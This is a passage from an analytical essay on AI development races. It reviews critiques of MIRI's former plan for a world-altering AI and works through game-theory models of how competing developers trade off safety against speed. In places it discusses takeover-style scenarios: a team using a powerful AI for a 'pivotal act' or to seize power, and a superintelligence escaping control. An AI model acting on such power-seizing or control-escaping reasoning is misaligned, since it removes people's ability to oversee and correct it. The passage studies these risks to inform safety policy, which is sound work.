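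5. The plan drew rivals into the race, among them DeepMind and OpenAI, as people could have foreseen, and it left little attention or money for anyone who wanted a pause.

The first argument matters most for a sovereign AI, because its makers cannot correct a philosophical mistake afterwards. Wei Dai had already asked in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) how a team could justify believing its answers to many different philosophical problems were complete and correct, given the poor record of past attempts. If a design depends on ten independent answers, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. He also asked how anyone would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if Yudkowsky was the only philosopher on the team.

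Wei Dai thinks it is a bad plan to put a philosophical theory into an AI on a deadline, especially a theory that most professional philosophers think is wrong. A commenter replies that somebody might reason correctly before convincing the whole field, and that academic philosophy might be too broken for its opinion to count. But the commenter also notes that being confident that others are wrong is different from being confident in one's own alternative. That distinction seems decisive for a design that nobody can undo. A task AI would need less philosophy, though Wei Dai says it would still depend on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

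The second argument concerns what he calls illegible problems, which are so obscure or hard to explain that the people deciding whether to launch may not take them into account. He says that a cautious team would never have felt sure enough to launch, which makes the plan pointless, and that a team that launched anyway would have been reckless. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, he had instead thought that people could largely foresee what kinds of problem they had to solve, but that the problems looked "superhumanly difficult", partly because there would be little opportunity for trial and error.

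An alignment researcher commenting on the 2025 essay proposes that a team could escape the dilemma by trying to solve alignment, launching if it succeeds and building nothing if it doesn't. The researcher would want the team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked everything several times and had followed "a sane and moral process" to decide on governance, even if that meant burning all the GPUs.

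Wei Dai asks what that process would be and whether anyone has written it down. He uses a comparison with cryptography to argue that a small team working quickly and in secret could not do the checking. He would be more comfortable if thousands of excellent researchers had examined a design for years or decades, in something like the open competitions that NIST, the American standards agency, uses to choose encryption methods. Even then, he would worry about problems nobody had thought of. He thinks it lucky that MIRI's ideas for building a safe AI were far from working, because if they had nearly worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

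The commenter has more faith in expert checking than Wei Dai does, and they disagree mainly about how high the standard should be in desperate circumstances. Wei Dai's dilemma is too simple if a rival is about to launch an AI that is less likely to be safe, because launching the team's own AI would then be neither pointless nor obviously reckless. His argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. A secret team has no good way of knowing whether its AI has a 40% chance of being safe or a 5% chance.

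The third and fourth arguments are about legitimacy, so better engineering would not resolve them. Wei Dai compares his fourth with the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Habryka objects to calling the old plan one to take over the world. He sees an enormous difference between trying to do that and advising whoever is going to build a powerful AI anyway, preferably somebody with legitimacy, on how to use it to make the world safe. After this discussion, Wei Dai changed "take over the world" to "world-altering". The distinction matters for judging MIRI's intentions, but the rest of humanity would have no more say in a pivotal act if a different company carried it out.

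Byrnes gives the broadest reply. He accepts that the first four points are very bad features of the situation, but says that every developer faces them. Even an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would have to choose its own metaethics and would overlook hidden problems, he argues. Some of its staff would end up able to seize enormous power. It would also put the whole world at risk against most people's wishes, and if it waited for everyone's consent, somebody else would build the AI first.

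His reply depends on his belief that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, so that people can delay it but not prevent it. If developers need enormous data centres, as the leading ones now do, governments are much more able to delay it, and the project that follows could have decades of open review. The four problems would remain but be milder. The fourth would also be less serious for an international laboratory if voters in many countries had approved it, even if its AI were no safer.

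Byrnes disputes the fifth argument, saying that Wei Dai conflates MIRI's attempt to build Friendly AI with Yudkowsky's public warnings about AI. Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel, but MIRI could have worked on Friendly AI without giving talks or introducing anyone. Byrnes doubts that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis started the company to beat MIRI. He guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Another commenter asks for evidence that the plan crowded out calls for a pause, and the essay gives little. The history supports the narrower claim that people who talked about the importance of superintelligence helped bring about a competitor. That would be a downside of warning people about AI, whether or not the person giving the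 warning planned to build it.

### Whether it matters who wins

Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the race altogether. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Making such an AI would normally take much trial and error, they say, and there is no room for that. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, though they neglected it. AI developers have no comparable manual. In their view, it therefore makes no difference whether good or bad people build a superintelligence, because it would not acquire its builders' preferences just because they built it.

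They think that p and r in the earlier formula, qp + (1 − q)r, are both close to zero, so raising q, the careful developer's chance of finishing first, achieves almost nothing. If the careful developer's AI has a 2% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 1% chance, guaranteeing that the careful developer wins raises humanity's chances by at most one percentage point. The developer's good intentions affect this calculation only if they change how the AI turns out.

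The strongest reason to think the leader's intentions matter is that they may affect whether anyone switches on a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as the most capable AI they have built stays below the level they know how to handle. Tests can show that they are about to cross that level, but this helps only if they can stop. A leader that intends to stop is therefore safer than one that does not, even if neither knows how to align a superintelligence. It could use its lead to show governments the evidence and ask them to stop everyone else.

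Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still oppose rushing ahead, because the reply only gives the leader a reason to stop, not a reason to finish. They could add that the leader's tests may miss the danger, and that a company that has spent years racing may not be willing to stop. If it stops and nobody else agrees to, its rivals will reach the same point a few weeks or months later and have to make the same decision.

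## Why competitors cut safety

The calculations so far have treated the safety of a rival's AI as fixed, but a rival chooses how careful to be, and its choice depends on how careful it expects everyone else to be. Most formal work on this choice builds on a short model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). The model explains how teams that would all prefer a safe AI can end up racing to build a dangerous one.

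### One choice per team

Suppose n teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m. Each team chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

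A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities range from 0 to m, so a larger m means that skill matters more compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If m is 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if m is 0.1, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes them all. As m approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for nobody to take any precautions.

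A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d gains if the cut turns a defeat into a win. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = es. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut lowers its expected payoff by d, because its AI is more likely to fail. In equilibrium, the expected gain equals the expected loss, and the resulting level of safety depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, they all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by d raises that chance by d/m. The gain is es × d/m and the loss is d/n, so

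s = m/(en), or 1 if m is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If each team knows only its own capability, a stronger team can afford more safety. A team with capability c wins if the other n − 1 teams are all weaker, which has probability (c/m)^(n−1). Let s′ be the extra safety that teams choose per unit of extra capability. A cut of d then carries a team past rivals up to d/(1 − s′) more capable than itself, which adds (n − 1)c^(n−2)/m^(n−1) × d/(1 − s′) to its chance of winning. Multiplying this by es and setting it equal to the loss, d(c/m)^(n−1), gives es(n − 1) = c(1 − s′). The solution is

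s = c/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1), or 1 if c is at least k.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let D be the gap between them. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth at most s − D, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than D/e, and the leader chooses

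s = D/e, or 1 if D is at least e.

With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, so its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster if m is small | Chance of disaster if m is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − m/(en), for m below en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − mn/((n + 1)k), for m below k | kⁿ/((n + 1)mⁿ) |
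| Everyone's capability | 1 − m/(e(n + 1)), for m below e | 1 − m/(e(n + 1)) + (m − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)mⁿ) |

Four examples show what these formulas imply.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (m) | Teams know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
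| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In the first row, k is 2, so the chance of disaster is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 0.33, when teams know only their own capability. When they know everyone's, it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 0.42.

When five teams know nothing, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 20% chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would have the same chance of winning and an expected value of 0.20, but any one of them could then gain by cutting its own safety a little.

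### More teams, less enmity, more information

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when teams know only their own capability and m is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

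Halving enmity also lowers the risk in every column, as the last two rows show. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. A merger also leaves fewer teams.

They were more surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when teams have no information, and that in the first row it rises as teams learn more. A strong team that doesn't know how capable its rivals are stays fairly careful because it will probably win. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it cuts safety to stay ahead.

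In the last row, however, where m and enmity are both half their first-row values, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity. Halving both leaves the risk at 0.42. When teams know only their own capability, safety is c/k. Capabilities are half as large, but k falls only from 2 to 1.5, so teams take fewer precautions and the risk rises from 0.33 to 0.56. With less enmity, a runner-up that can see it is well behind is willing to let the leader win, but a weak team that cannot see its rivals' capabilities cuts safety in case they are weak too. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, full information is more dangerous again once m exceeds 1.67.

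This result is a poor argument for keeping developers ignorant in general, because it concerns information about who is ahead, not about whether an AI is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity between developers.

### What the model leaves out

All the teams have the same enmity and aversion to disaster, so none of them is a careful developer. If one of the five teams that know nothing took full precautions anyway while the others carried on as before, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 3%, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to 58%.

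A different model gives a careful player even less influence. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, even if some value winning more than others. Whether a given level is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player.

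Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also let each team choose only once, so a team cannot become more careful after an alarming test, wait for safety research to progress or respond to a rival's actions. Since one team always wins, the teams cannot all decide against building the AI. Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and restart, and rivals in their model sometimes prefer to pause.

The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, though all five in the example would gain from a binding promise to take full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds an agreement to share the winnings to a version of the model. Sharing makes losing less painful, so it has much the same effect as lower enmity. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find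 that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### When the competitors can wait

The option to wait changes which position in a race is most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels. In each period, a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

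Both states value winning at 0, losing at −e and a disaster at −1. The game often has several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues focus on the one with the lowest chance of disaster. Their results therefore describe races in which the states coordinate as well as they can.

At the lowest levels of enmity, both states can wait until one has mastered the technology, and nobody causes a disaster. At moderate levels, a state that is behind usually waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. This agrees with the earlier model, in which a close rival forces the leader to cut safety. But if enmity is high and the trailing state's crude version has a reasonable chance of working, that state deploys it immediately. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and the race would become safer.

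One complication in the case for a long national lead is that it may leave a hostile rival feeling that a gamble is its only chance. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous rival is behind the leader, but not hopelessly so. Outsiders could reduce the risk by helping the rival catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the rival gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

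*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of going first can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait out of self-interest, to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk itself.

### When the stronger team can lose

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and luck changes how much a team gains by cutting safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model for two states but adds a quantity called decisiveness. If one state's score is x higher than the other's, its odds of winning are exp(decisiveness × x) to 1. A score 0.1 higher gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65% chance when it is 6.

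Less decisive races are usually safer because a state has less reason to sacrifice safety for a small advantage that luck may cancel out. Information about capabilities is also less dangerous in these races. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and m = 1.44, the added danger when states are close outweighs the added safety when they are far apart only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy. Ignorance of one's own capability is still at least as safe as private knowledge of it.

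The danger of openness depends on how much a small lead is worth. Public rankings of the best models could make the race more reckless if AI leads to an intelligence explosion that gives everything to whoever is a few weeks ahead. The same rankings may make the race less reckless if several developers are likely to reach powerful AI and coexist.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Suppose that both sides contribute equally to the overall danger, that neither knows its own capability, and that enmity is 1, so neither gains anything from making its rival's victory safer. Each side then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, because its precautions do only half as much to protect its own victory. The exception is when capability matters so much that full safety was already worthwhile.

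The race to build long-range nuclear missiles has been used as a historical example of dangerous secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that a false belief about being behind can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the figures cover the missiles each side built, not the precautions it skipped.

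### Fewer companies or more

The Armstrong model suggests that more AI companies would mean more danger, even though regulators usually welcome competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger part of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

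They also find that firms keep racing even when there are so many of them that AGI has a negative expected value for the firms. Below that critical number, a firm expects to benefit if somebody achieves AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well join and hope to win. This could help explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still building it. They may want a rule that slows everyone because slowing down alone would only help their rivals.

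The critical number of firms also affects whether a government should limit their resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises risk when there are more firms than the critical number. When there are fewer, it lowers risk because the extra resources can go toward safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI but could make a small industry less safe.

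Gan assumes instead that each new laboratory brings its own computing power. In an illustrative scenario, two racing laboratories each put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three laboratories, these figures rise to 50% and 75%. With four, each puts all the computing power it can into capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. These probabilities depend on assumptions fitted to a scenario in which a three-way race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

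Polborn's 2025 model gives the opposite result. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the results differ because of the models' settings, not because economists disagree. Firms in the 2026 model divide resources between speed and safety, which is closer to what AI companies do than choosing how far to push a single unsafe activity, as in the 2025 model. Even so, a government deciding whether to allow a merger should understand why fewer firms are safer in a particular model before relying on it.

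### Helping the careful developer

Governments and chip suppliers could try to make the race safer by giving the most responsible company cheaper computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this idea in a model where developers buy computing power. They divide it between performance, which raises their own chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms them all.

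A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race almost perfectly safe, whichever developer receives it. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. This depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also profits from a more capable AI, or from getting one sooner, might keep going fast even without rivals.

A smaller subsidy often reduces total safety if the company that receives it is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. The rivals may cut corners to keep up, and the subsidized company may not be careful enough to make up for that.

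Which developer to subsidise also depends on why one is more careful than the other. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer wrongly believes that safety is very easy, subsidising the other is better. But if the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often better. That developer then feels less pressure to rush, while its more cautious rival does not cut safety much in response.

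Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. They note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently from those in the model, which all want to win. Their results still cast some doubt on the idea of improving the race by giving a slightly more responsible company a modest advantage.

### When cheaper safety makes AI safer

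In the Armstrong model, reducing how much precautions slow a team down never raises the chance of disaster. Suppose full safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole point, which has the same effect as doubling m. For the five teams in the example, the chance of disaster falls from 0.60 to 0.20 if they know nothing, from 0.67 to 0.33 if they know their own capability, and from 0.67 to 0.45 if they know everyone's. Teams that know nothing still give up 0.4 points of speed each, but they get twice as much safety.

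In Gan's model, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit across the improvements Gan tests. When the same safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody sped up. But the laboratories raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring safety work has a similar side effect. A rule that raises safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% cuts the risk to 53.6%, but the laboratories put all of the remaining 75% into capability.

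When competitors can wait, making the technology less dangerous can increase the total risk. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back. They deploy only the weaker version, and only if the laggard catches up. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements lower the overall risk again, but it stays above 5% even when the chance per deployment is 5%, the lowest in the example. That is still higher than when the states held back.

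The Armstrong model cannot produce this effect because in it somebody always builds the AI. Safety improvements raise total safety most reliably when developers would have gone ahead anyway. Bitter rivals are more likely to do so, and Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are less likely to backfire between them. If fear was holding competitors back, a small improvement may persuade them to go ahead while most of the danger remains.

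Cheaper computing power is a separate matter, because it pays for both safety and performance. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, let x be the computing power a developer spends on safety, y the amount it spends on performance and k the resulting performance. Then

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × x^α × k^(−θ), where k = B × y^β.

Here A and B measure how productive the spending is, α and β measure how quickly its benefits grow, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical competitors less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller.

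Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). Doubling both kinds of spending lowers that chance to 74% if θ is 2 and raises it to 83% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with scale on certain tests, but say researchers know far less about this than about how performance improves. Nobody has measured θ for the kind of AI that could cause an existential catastrophe.

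The leading AI companies were already building the most capable models they could in 2026, so most of them resemble the developers who would go ahead anyway. Making safety easier to achieve would probably help there, even if the companies used part of the benefit to move faster. It is more likely to backfire where people are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues' example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have hesitated to use for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety might persuade them to deploy weapons that are still very dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers in such cases could sometimes wait to share their results until they can make the technology much safer, or work first on a less powerful version that governments could use instead.

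## When rivals would choose to slow down

In the Armstrong model, somebody always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how dangerous it will be. Real companies and governments can also slow down or stop. Whether self-interest would lead them to depends mostly on what they expect their rivals to do and how much of the danger they share.

### Two dilemmas

People who think that nobody will stop usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the usual case for racing with these payoffs for one country.

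| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Both countries therefore race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to both of them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −1 |
| Country races | 2.6 | 0.8 |

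A country still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does worse by racing if its rival holds back, because it would create a danger that otherwise would not exist. The shared risk has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Both countries racing is still a Nash equilibrium, but so is both holding back, which they prefer.

At a 10% risk, once the catastrophe is worse than −6, a country does better to hold back if it is sure its rival will too. A worse catastrophe never gives a country a reason to hold back while its rival races, since it would suffer equally either way. But it does lower how sure a country must be of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. In the table above, it must be at least 82% sure. That threshold falls to 56% if the catastrophe is worth −20, and to 16% at −100.

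The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing country instead adds its own independent 10% risk, the total risk when both race is 19%. In that case, if the payoff from a catastrophe is below −18, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, so it doesn't need to trust its rival.

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer explores the same distinction in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Each party chooses whether to start a process in which an AI designs its own more capable successor. A party that starts one gains 1, but the process does expected damage r to each party. If the damage from two such processes adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1, and nobody should start when r is above 1. If such processes instead either always end humanity or never do, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger,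 and the game is a trust dilemma whenever r is above 1. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

Conitzer illustrates how odd the bad equilibrium is by imagining two neighbours in a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. If one lights candles and the material is flammable, the whole house burns down, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. It is hard to see why either would start, and Conitzer's best explanation is habit. They used to light tiny candles that never set fire to anything, and when the shops began to sell only very large ones, each still expected the other to light them. AI developers may likewise expect one another to take a far more dangerous step simply because they have all taken the less dangerous ones.

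### The case that AI is a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma. It starts by assuming, as supporters of the race do, that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival.

The same beliefs imply that a rival might attack the leader's data centres if it thought it was losing, and that progress fast enough to give one country such an advantage would leave little time to develop ways to control the AI. Even if the system were fully obedient, the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

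Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold was 82% in the earlier example, so it depends heavily on how bad a state thinks even a successful race would be.

They also describe a case in which a state would build the AI. In it, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It builds because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for waiting. If an agreement with inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, the United States would wait.

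Inspections make cheating visible, so a side that cheats can no longer expect to race alone, although what either side gains by racing stays the same. But inspectors may also learn military secrets, which is one reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a relatively easy case because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and would not yet be part of the economy. This is more plausible for a secret government programme than for the companies leading in 2026, whose most capable models are also commercial products.

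Robin Young made a similar claim in *Who's Driving?* in January 2025. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explain the argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Racing, it holds, makes war and loss of control so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound course for a rational state. Both versions apply only to people who expect AI to give the winner a decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to make its economy only somewhat richer and its army only somewhat stronger has less to fear from the race, though also less to gain from winning.

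### Whether there is anything to win

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues against people who want to hurry but think AI is an ordinary technology. Nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that mattered to the balance of power. Edison and Ford got rich, but every developed country ended up with these technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has slightly worse aircraft.

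The exception is a sudden leap, in which an AI improves itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. But its makers would then have no chance to fix the system at one level before it reached the next, and everyone Alexander knows who expects such a leap also expects it to go badly. So alignment matters most in the same scenarios where winning is vital. If some people had solved alignment, Alexander would prefer that everyone adopt their solution and, failing that, would want them to win.

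This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger and still insists on speed. It covers cases between the stealth bomber and the overnight leap less well. A country whose AI doubled the speed of its military research for two years might gain a large advantage without a leap, but Alexander concedes only that AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether going fast serves even a selfish racer. Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what would serve their interests. Chess champions may play chess fiercely, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, several cities might each rush to bring in a wooden horse before their enemies got one, without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use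 the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals who supposedly have to keep racing, but these justifications hold only if racing is in the racer's interest.

The image fits best when the danger falls mainly on whoever takes the risk. A city that suspects there are soldiers in its horse should leave it outside whatever its neighbours do, because the soldiers would mainly harm that city. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm everyone, as in Conitzer's flammable house, so holding back would not protect a country from its rival's mistake.

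Grace also pointed out, in a 2023 essay for Time, that the people who decide may have different payoffs from everyone else. It may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it could matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. The same game can therefore be a trust dilemma for two countries and a prisoner's dilemma for the companies inside them.

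### Two companies that can change speed

In the tables so far, each player chooses once whether to race or hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Each firm's capability grows at its chosen speed, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

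A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = exp(a × own capability − b × rival's capability), with a greater than b.

If the firms pace, they move together at speed g, exactly as fast as safety allows, and their profits grow at the rate g(a − b) without risk. If they race, profits grow at the faster rate a − b but the firms face the hazard. Suppose the hazard is a constant h whenever capability is ahead of safety, and let i be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. For each dollar of current annual profit, the two futures are worth

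pacing: 1/(i − g(a − b))

racing: 1/(i + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth more when h exceeds (1 − g)(a − b). If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and a − b = 0.1, the threshold is 5% a year.

Above that threshold, both firms would choose pacing if they could decide together. Pacing is also an equilibrium when they can see each other's capability, because if one firm speeds up, its rival does too at once, and the first firm ends up in a joint race that it likes less than pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium too, so the threshold does not guarantee that they will pace.

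Suppose a firm is exactly at the limit of what is safe and one unit of capability ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 1/(1 − g) years, and until then nobody is in danger. The firm avoids a cumulative hazard of h/(1 − g) but gives up its lead, which lowers the logarithm of its profit by a. The firm benefits from slowing down only if h is greater than (1 − g)a. Below that level, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

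With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the two thresholds divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth $10 for each dollar of current profit and racing about $6.70, yet two firms that expect each other to race will keep racing. The middle region, where this trust dilemma occurs, is wider when a rival's progress hurts more. If a were 1 and b were 0.9, the lower threshold would still be 5%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 50% a year. When the market is close to winner-takes-all, the region covers almost the whole range of hazards.

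Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. With g = 0.8 in the example, the thresholds fall to 2% and 6%. Safety research therefore makes firms more willing to hold back here, whereas in several of the models in which somebody always builds the AI, competitors used part of the benefit of safety research to go faster.

The firms also have to start slowing down before capability gets too far ahead of safety. After that, a pause is less attractive because the firms stop growing while the danger from their existing systems continues. With the numbers above and a hazard of 10%, two evenly matched firms would pause rather than race only if safety could catch up within about three years and three months.

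### What hidden progress does

Companies do not see each other's best models until some time after they are built. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays secret for a fixed period before the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks a tacit agreement can then race unnoticed for the whole period. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but never closes the gap. A longer period of secrecy gives the firm a larger lead and a stronger incentive to break the agreement.

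If the hazard is in the top region, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. In the middle region they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and in the bottom region they can't sustain it at all. By the paper's formula, the two firms in the example could tolerate nearly six years of secrecy if the hazard were 10% a year, one year if it were 6%, and less than three months if it were 5.2%. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the risk is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

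The companies could shorten the delay by letting outsiders see unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having evaluators work inside the laboratory, such as staff of the testing organisation METR. Openness made races more dangerous in the Armstrong model, where a team that learned how close its rivals were could respond only by cutting safety, but these companies can respond by slowing down.

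The result depends on the firms agreeing about the danger. If the true hazard is 10% but one firm's managers believe it is 3%, they will think racing is better for the two firms combined, and monitoring will not change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster. Managers who also cared about other people's lives would slow down at lower levels of risk.

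### Why three laboratories hurry

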